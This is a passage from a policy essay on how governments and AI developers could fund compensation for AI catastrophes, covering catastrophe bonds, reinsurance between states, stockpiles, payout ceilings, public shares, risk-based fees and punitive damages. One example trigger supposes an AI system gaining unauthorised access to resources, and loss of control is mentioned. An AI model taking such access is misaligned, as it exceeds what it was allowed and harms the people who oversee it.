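Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose such bonds for AI developers in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). They suggest holding the collateral in "safe, liquid assets", which today would usually mean government debt. A developer would pay investors a yearly return that depended partly on an independent rating of its safety practices, so safer companies would pay less.

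Reti and Weil estimate the size of the market for the bonds from what developers might spend. If five companies each paid $10 million a year, and investors required an annual return of 10 to 14 percent, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. That return is the sum of an assumed expected loss of 2 percent a year and four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

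Even $5 billion of catastrophe bonds would cover only 5 percent of a class A loss. Covering the full $100 billion would cost developers $10 billion to $14 billion a year at these rates. That is more than the $8.7 billion annual contribution to a class A fund, and the payments would not stop after ten years. The bonds would provide full cover from the first day, whereas the fund would take ten years to fill. But the world's catastrophe bond market is only about $60 billion, so investors would be unlikely to supply $100 billion for a risk that nobody has measured.

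Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger:

- Damages awarded by a court would match the harm closely, but could take years.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above a set level, would allow quick payment but might not match the harm.
- Total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, though careful developers might share the cost of careless ones.

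One suggestion is to combine the methods, for example by moving the money into escrow after a technical failure and releasing it once a court has confirmed liability. The choice of method affects how quickly a bond pays. The Chicago Fed found that past bonds based on the sponsor's actual losses took two to three years to pay, while those based on industry losses or physical measurements took about three months.

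Industry totals can still lead to disputes. A bond called Mariah Re covered American tornado losses above $825 million. In 2011 the firm that calculated the losses reclassified one Kansas storm as having struck a metropolitan area, which raised its estimate of total losses from $837 million to $955 million. Investors had expected to lose about $12 million but lost the full $100 million. Deciding which losses an AI system had caused would leave far more room for such disputes.

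Investors would also face losses at a bad time, because a catastrophe that triggered the bonds would probably lower AI share prices too. Reti and Weil expect some investors to protect themselves by betting against technology companies, which would shift the risk to whoever took the other side of the bet. None of this would affect claimants once the investors' money was in the collateral account, but investors might refuse to buy new bonds after the first catastrophe, leaving no cover for a second.

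### Help from other states

Governments can insure one another by agreeing to share losses. Suppose ten equally rich states agree to split any loss equally. If a cyberattack costs one of them $1 trillion, each pays $100 billion, so a class B loss becomes ten class A losses. But if the same failure costs all ten states $1 trillion each, every state owes $1 trillion of the $10 trillion total, and the agreement moves no money.

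Such an arrangement already exists for natural disasters in the Caribbean. A regional insurance facility, set up with help from the World Bank, paid Haiti a little over $20 million within 14 days of Hurricane Matthew in 2016, though this covered only about 1 percent of the damage. The payment came quickly because it was based on measurements of the storm, so damaged Haitian offices did not have to assess each loss.

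Reinsurance between states would work best for attacks on one country's power grid or payment systems. The rest of the world produces about $85 trillion a year. If it were unharmed and agreed to pay half of an American class C loss, it would owe $5 trillion, about 6 percent of its annual output, which is within the range of past guarantees that succeeded. Politics would be the greater obstacle. Icelandic voters twice rejected terms for repaying Britain and the Netherlands, and foreign voters might be no more willing to pay for harm that an American company had caused. Member states could reduce this risk by paying into a common fund beforehand.

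A faulty AI model used in every member country, or a pandemic, could make the agreement fail completely. Spreading risk across countries would also work less well for AI than for earthquakes because many countries buy AI from the same few companies.

### Stockpiles of goods

A stockpile protects claimants from rising prices. If a government stores $10 billion of medicines and their price then doubles, it can still treat as many people as before, while $10 billion in cash would buy enough for only half as many.

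A government might stockpile masks, antibiotics and vaccine-making equipment for an engineered pandemic. For an attack on the power grid, it might stockpile large transformers, which can take manufacturers years to replace. A transformer that restores power in a week prevents months of lost income, so the stockpile reduces the claims as well as helping to meet them.

A state that stockpiles supplies has to guess correctly what people will need. The US national stockpile holds enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population, but in early 2020 it had only about 40 million masks, roughly 1 percent of what officials thought the country would need in a year of a severe pandemic. The government had handed out many masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. Medicines and masks also expire, so governments must keep buying supplies they may never use. Physical supplies also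 can't make up for some losses, such as falsified records or the income of a bankrupt company.

Stockpiles could therefore help in the first months of even a class C catastrophe, though they could replace only a small part of the loss. They would be most useful alongside money, especially for people who could not wait for a claim payment.

### A ceiling on the promise

A ceiling protects the state's credit because lenders know the most it can owe. Without one, they might fear that a class C loss would add $10 trillion to US debt. With a ceiling of $3 trillion, or 10 percent of annual output, the legal obligation would stay within what past guarantors paid. But claimants with $10 trillion of losses would receive only 30 cents per dollar.

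A ceiling on total payments makes it harder to pay quickly, because officials cannot calculate each person's share until they know the sum of all claims. With a limit for each claimant instead, the state could start paying at once, but it would not know the total cost in advance because it would not know how many people would claim. If the limit were $100,000, 20 million claims could cost up to $2 trillion. The state could combine the two limits by paying every claimant a small fixed sum immediately and later dividing whatever remained below the total ceiling.

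A state could also cap total payouts at a share of its output, so that its obligation falls when its ability to pay does. For example, a cap of 10 percent of output in the year after the catastrophe would drop from $3 trillion to $2.4 trillion if output fell by a fifth.

Setting the figure requires estimates of losses that have never happened. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest copying the US terrorism insurance programme, which every year gives insurers a detailed scenario and makes them estimate what they and the government would pay. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. In one of its modelled cases, an attack on nuclear power plants causes losses of more than $240 billion. If all the losses qualified for cover, the programme's $100 billion limit would cover at most 42 cents per dollar. An annual exercise for AI could warn legislators about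 such gaps, though the estimates would be less reliable for catastrophes unlike anything insurers have seen.

A ceiling on cover is one of the few remedies that could make a promise about class D losses credible, because it would let the state decide how much extra to pay once it knew what it could afford. Voters could still demand more than the ceiling allows. New Zealand's government took over AMI's claims despite the legal limit on EQC's cover.

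### Public shares in AI companies

Governments could also build a fund out of shares in the companies that create the risk. In 2021 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed an annual tax on large companies of 2.5 percent of their market value, paid in shares to a public fund. The US government has already taken a stake in one technology company, acquiring about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

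The value of such a fund would depend on how AI caused the harm. Suppose a state owns $500 billion of AI shares. If an AI-enabled attack discredits the technology and the shares fall 80 percent, the state has $100 billion left when the claims arrive, an example of wrong-way risk. If AI instead succeeds so well that it replaces millions of workers, the shares might triple in value and give the state $1.5 trillion to support those workers, an example of right-way risk.

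Most proposed backstops would cover attacks, accidents and loss of control, so the first case matters more for them. Owning shares would add to the exposure the state already has through its tax revenue. It might also make a government slower to restrict a dangerous product, since a strict rule could reduce the value of its fund.

A government that received the shares for free would still be better off with them, and it would not have to keep them. Norway receives much of its public income from oil but invests its savings abroad, so a fall in the oil price does not reduce both at once. A government could likewise sell AI shares gradually while they were valuable and buy assets less dependent on AI. It would give up some of the gains if AI succeeded, but it would keep more of the money if a catastrophe discredited the technology.

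## What premiums should charge for when the state could not pay

A guarantee has to compensate victims, but it can also make developers take more care. Compensation depends on what the state can pay after a catastrophe, but developers pay their premiums beforehand, while they are solvent and the government is working normally. The right premium could therefore make a catastrophe less likely even if the state could not pay for it.

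Lakdawalla and Talley, an economist and a law professor, recommend a similar division for terrorism. Possible targets would join a mutual public insurance pool, which would give them a reason to take precautions, and victims would receive compensation directly.

### Trout's fee, step by step

Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program would repeat the same steps at regular intervals, such as every year:

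1. A government agency estimates how much harm each kind of disaster would do.
2. It asks experts how likely each disaster would be, within a given period, if a developer trained a model with a given amount of computing power.
3. It uses their answers to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
4. Developers that took part in the survey may train new frontier models. They pay a fee for each training run, according to its computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
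5. The government spends the fees on public projects such as safety research, and pays the damages if a disaster occurs.

Developers would answer the survey alongside independent experts, insurers and government agencies. They know most about their own models, but they would save money by understating the risk. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how many others will choose each answer. They score well if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

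information score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

In a hypothetical survey, 30 percent of respondents put the yearly chance of a disaster above one in 1,000, but on average the group predicted that only 15 percent would. The 30 percent each score ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15), or about 0.69. The other 70 percent each score about −0.19, because the group expected them to be 85 percent. The method favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone with an unusual view expects it to be more common than the rest of the group does.

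Honesty is the best strategy only for respondents who expect most others to be honest, so Trout would make independent experts the large majority of respondents. Developers would also need a reward larger than what they could save by lying. If a low answer would cut a developer's fees by $10 million, the survey would have to put more than $10 million at stake. Alternatively, the agency could ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Those answers would then affect only its competitors' fees, which would remove its reason to understate the risk but might tempt it to exaggerate the risk. Trout would also fine developers for collusion and reward whistleblowers.

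A deeper problem is that the method compares experts' answers only with each other, not with actual disasters, so if most experts made the same mistake, it could reward them for it. Official estimates can be far off. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that in the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 reactor years, while a government report expected one in every 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be the right order of magnitude. In the four-class example, an estimate 50 times too low would reduce the yearly charge for class D from $10 billion to $200 million. Nuclear insurers had a reason to be accurate because their own money was at risk, but nobody would have that reason when estimating a loss too large to insure.

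Trout would share out the research money through quadratic financing, in which the government adds more to projects with many contributors. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, the project's total budget is

budget = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, giving the project $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. Safety research often helps every developer, so each would prefer to let the others pay for it. The larger subsidy for joint funding counteracts this, but a developer could collect it by posing as several contributors. Trout accepts that both the survey and the funding method need more testing.

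Fees spent on research could help prevent a catastrophe, but they would not be available for claims, so victims would depend entirely on what the state could raise afterwards. Saving small fees instead would not help victims much. At $4 billion a year and a real return of 3 percent, the fees would grow to about $46 billion in ten years, less than half of a class A loss.

### Why the fee should follow the harm

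An insurer normally sets premiums according to the claims it expects to pay. In the four-class example, a state that did this would charge $4 billion a year, although the expected loss is $18 billion. Trout also describes his fee as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they impose on others. A pollution tax can reduce pollution even if the government gives none of the money to the people harmed. An AI fee could reduce risk in the same way, but only if it reflected the whole $18 billion.

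The table shows how much developers would save in fees if they halved the probability of each class of loss.

| Class | Expected harm a year | Expected payout a year | Saving if the fee follows payouts | Saving if the fee follows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| B | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| C | $5 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
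| D | $10 billion | $0 | $0 | $5 billion |
| All | $18 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $9 billion |

A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a class D loss would prevent an average of $5 billion of harm a year. But if the fee followed payouts, the precaution would save developers nothing. They would do better to spend the money on preventing class B losses, even though those account for only a fifth as much expected harm.

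When the fee is based on what the state would pay out, wrong-way risk also makes the most damaging disasters cheaper to insure. If the state could pay only $1 trillion after a class C loss, instead of $2 trillion, the total fee would fall from $4 billion to $3.5 billion. In the earlier example of a cyberattack that ruined claims records, the state could pay only $20 billion of a $100 billion loss in time. A developer whose model made such an attack possible would therefore pay a fifth as much as one whose model might cause a $100 billion loss but leave public offices intact.

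A state could in principle charge AI developers a fee for the risk of extinction, even though no payout would be possible. If the loss is valued at $110,000 trillion, a one-in-a-million yearly risk would cost developers about $110 billion a year, and a risk ten times as high would cost them $1.1 trillion a year.

If developers could not afford the full charge, the government could give them a fixed rebate that did not depend on their risk. Suppose it charged $18 billion for the harm and returned $8 billion. Halving the chance of a class D loss would still save developers $5 billion. But the rebate would also make dangerous systems cheaper to build, which might lead companies to build more of them.

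The fee should also be lower for developers who take effective precautions. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators could not lower them by running the plant more safely. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault, because a developer could reduce it by training a smaller model, but not by protecting the model from theft or testing it for longer. In his 2026 article, Trout argues that even crude premiums restrain excessive activity. Such premiums could slow the largest training runs, but they would do little to make each run safer. To reward safety as well, the agency would have to assess each developer's precautions separately.

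The same difficulty arose with insurance against enemy attack. Jack Hirshleifer, the RAND economist who later doubted that the state could compensate people after a nuclear war, proposed such insurance in *War Damage Insurance* (1953). Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, credit him with one of the first analyses of how insurance and self-protection interact in war. He suggested starting from fire insurance premiums, which *The Vulnerability of the United States to Enemy Attack* (1954) considered inadequate. Fire premiums depend largely on a building's construction and fire protection, so on their own they would give an owner little reason to build outside a likely target city. The 1954 article also called for compulsory insurance, whereas Hirshleifer preferred a voluntary programme. An AI fee above the expected payout would have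 to be compulsory, because few developers would choose to pay $18 billion for $4 billion of cover.

### Weil's punitive damages and Trout's objections

Gabriel Weil would charge developers through the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Ordinary liability therefore has little effect on the worst risks. In an article for Noema, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, whose developer could not pay the damages.

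Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that involve the same danger. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In a simplified version of the calculation, the extra damages in each case are

extra damages = expected uninsurable harm a year ÷ expected number of qualifying cases a year

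If the uninsurable harm averaged $10 billion a year and ten qualifying cases arose each year, courts would add $1 billion to each award. If only one case arose every ten years, they would have to add $100 billion, which might bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts a version of this limit in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, where he says that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal the danger.

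Trout objects to the scheme on grounds of due process, the scarcity of suitable smaller harms and the inconsistency of courts' estimates. He adds that it would require a major change across all of tort law, and he doubts that such an indirect signal would make developers more careful.

Existing US law supports the constitutional objection. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. For a $10 million accident, that would limit them to about $90 million, far below the $1 billion in the example. In 2007 the court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and the possible victims of a future catastrophe are all outside it. A legislature might avoid some of these problems by imposing a fixed charge on developers after a near miss.

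Weil had partly addressed the problem of finding suitable cases before Trout's paper appeared, saying in an online comment that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Suppose an AI model helps a criminal make a poison that injures five people. If better screening of dangerous requests would also make an engineered pandemic less likely, the court could add punitive damages. The court should not add them if a model gives a customer bad tax advice, because better tax training would do nothing to prevent a pandemic.

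Weil also admitted that developers might concentrate on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little about the catastrophe, so he would make the punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks rise and fall together. In the poison example, a developer might block only the names of well-known poisons, which would prevent many small cases but hardly hinder an expert trying to create a new virus. A court would have to recognise the difference, and Trout doubts that courts can make this kind of estimate well.

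Weil again proposed punitive damages in a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, according to the college's notice (Harvard College, 2026). He combined them with strict liability, under which developers pay whether or not they were at fault, and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Trout's fee works better for a risk that comes without warning, because developers pay it even if no accident ever happens. Weil's scheme is stronger where accidents are common, since a court can learn from a real failure what a survey of experts might miss. The two could also be combined, with courts taking their estimate of the uninsurable harm from Trout's survey and the agency raising a developer's fee after an accident. The government would have to subtract punitive damages from later fees, or developers would pay twice for the same risk.

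### Why a broken promise could be worse than none

A guarantee the state cannot honour could weaken developers' existing incentives. In his later work on insurance as regulation, Trout finds little evidence that major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. These companies could pay for many disasters themselves, and their owners would lose future profits if a larger disaster bankrupted them.

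Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion would lose everything in a class D catastrophe. At a yearly probability of 0.01 percent, its expected loss is $200 million a year, a small fraction of the $10 billion of expected harm but still a reason to be careful. If the state took over the developer's liability and charged a fee based on payouts, the developer would pay nothing for this risk and lose that reason to be careful. A better law would release the developer only from claims that the state had paid.

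The promise could also mislead the public. A hospital that expected the government to replace its lost income might cancel its own insurance or keep less cash. If the state then failed to pay, the hospital would be worse off than without the promise. A fee could mislead people in this way even if it made developers careful, particularly if the government called it an insurance premium, because most people would assume that $18 billion of premiums bought $18 billion of expected cover.

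Charity hazard affects developers too. Trout criticises the US terrorism programme because it charges essentially flat rates and collects them only after an attack. He cites evidence that insurers have been less careful under it than under similar programmes in other rich countries. The government phased out its original nuclear indemnity and made the industry share more of the risk because it feared charity hazard. But both programmes increased private insurance, which may have left fewer losses for the state to cover.

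Governments also find it hard to charge enough for insurance. The US National Flood Insurance Program borrowed heavily from the Treasury after its premiums failed to cover its claims, and Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt in 2017. Legislators face pressure from voters who own homes to keep flood premiums low, and they would face similar pressure from AI companies' lobbyists to keep AI fees low.

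Lakdawalla and Zanjani describe a case where it can make sense to encourage people to take less care. When one building hires guards, terrorists may attack a less protected building instead, so the guards make their employer safer but put a neighbour at greater risk. Subsidised insurance can reduce this wasteful competition. AI misuse can shift similarly, because a criminal whom one model refuses may try another. A developer's fee should therefore fall only to the extent that its precautions reduce total risk. But most AI precautions protect the public rather than divert harm to someone else, so discouraging them is a poor idea.

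Trout replies to the charity hazard objection that the state is an implicit insurer anyway. This is convincing for smaller losses. If the government would pay for a class A or B catastrophe whatever the law said, charging for that help in advance is better than giving it away.

But the state's implicit exposure cannot exceed what it would be able to pay. In the four-class example, that is at most $4 billion a year, so implicit exposure cannot justify a higher fee. The other $14 billion must be justified on the ground that developers impose this harm on other people. For class D, the argument from implicit exposure fails completely, because the state could not rescue anyone and a formal promise would only create a false expectation.

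The argument is also no reason to release developers from liability. A government can help victims without paying the debts of the company that harmed them. If the company survives, the government can recover some of the money from it.

### Choosing between a guarantee, a tax and direct limits

A government could charge developers for the expected harm without promising to pay their damages. Developers would remain liable, so the tax should exclude whatever damages they could pay themselves:

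tax = expected harm − expected damages that developers can pay

Suppose a single developer with $50 billion of assets caused all the losses in the four-class example. Every loss exceeds its assets, so it would pay $50 billion in 1.26 percent of years, or an average of $0.63 billion a year. The tax would add about $17.4 billion a year, bringing the developer's average annual cost to $18 billion, the same as under a fee based on the harm. Nobody would mistake the tax for insurance cover, and the government could still give victims whatever relief it could afford.

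But a tax gives claimants no assurance and would not attract insurers the way public cover did for nuclear power and terrorism. It could also drive developers to train their models abroad, unless the government taxed every model sold in its market. A compulsory insurance fee would be just as likely to do so.

A government could combine the two and state the charges separately. In the example, developers would pay $4 billion each year for a guarantee capped at $2 trillion and another $14 billion each year as a tax on harm that the guarantee would not cover. Developers would have the full incentive to be careful, and the public would know which part of the developers' payments bought protection.

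| Arrangement | Developers' yearly charge | What claimants can rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee with a fee that follows payouts | $4 billion | Up to $2 trillion, if the state survives | No incentive to prevent class D |
| Guarantee with a fee that follows harm | $18 billion | The same | The public may overestimate its cover |
| Tax without a guarantee | $17.4 billion, plus damages | Only what developers can pay | Insurers may stay out of the market |
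| Guarantee plus a separate tax | $4 billion and $14 billion | Up to $2 trillion, if the state survives | Needs reliable estimates of rare risks |

All these charges depend on probabilities that nobody knows well. At a yearly risk of one in 10,000, developers should pay $10 billion for class D. At one in 100, they should pay $1 trillion, more than the $725 billion that four of the largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. If credible experts disagreed this widely, their estimates would imply anything from a bearable tax to an effective ban.

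A direct limit may then be safer. A government could forbid developers to train models above a certain size until they had passed security tests, or to release a model that helped people create pandemic viruses. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a limit works better than a tax when a regulator is unsure what compliance will cost and harm rises steeply with each extra unit of activity. A tax set slightly too low could lead companies to exceed a safe level of activity. Harm from AI would rise this steeply if a slightly more capable model could turn a containable accident into a worldwide catastrophe.

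Limits work only if regulators know which activities are dangerous and can detect violations, and a badly chosen threshold could block useful systems while missing harmful ones. Trout does not expect insurance to replace regulation, but he thinks pricing risks would help regulators understand what to require. Weil (2024) gives liability a larger role in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a reply to three scholars who would use it mainly to fill gaps until the government had proper regulations. His case is strongest for harms preceded by smaller accidents, since he accepts that liability works poorly without such warnings.

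*Economics of Catastrophes* observes that neither insurance nor liability would have worked for a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments instead tried to prevent one through deterrence, treaties limiting their weapons, and direct lines of communication. For AI catastrophes that would leave no functioning state, a fee could still encourage caution, but a developer that could afford the fee could keep taking the risk.
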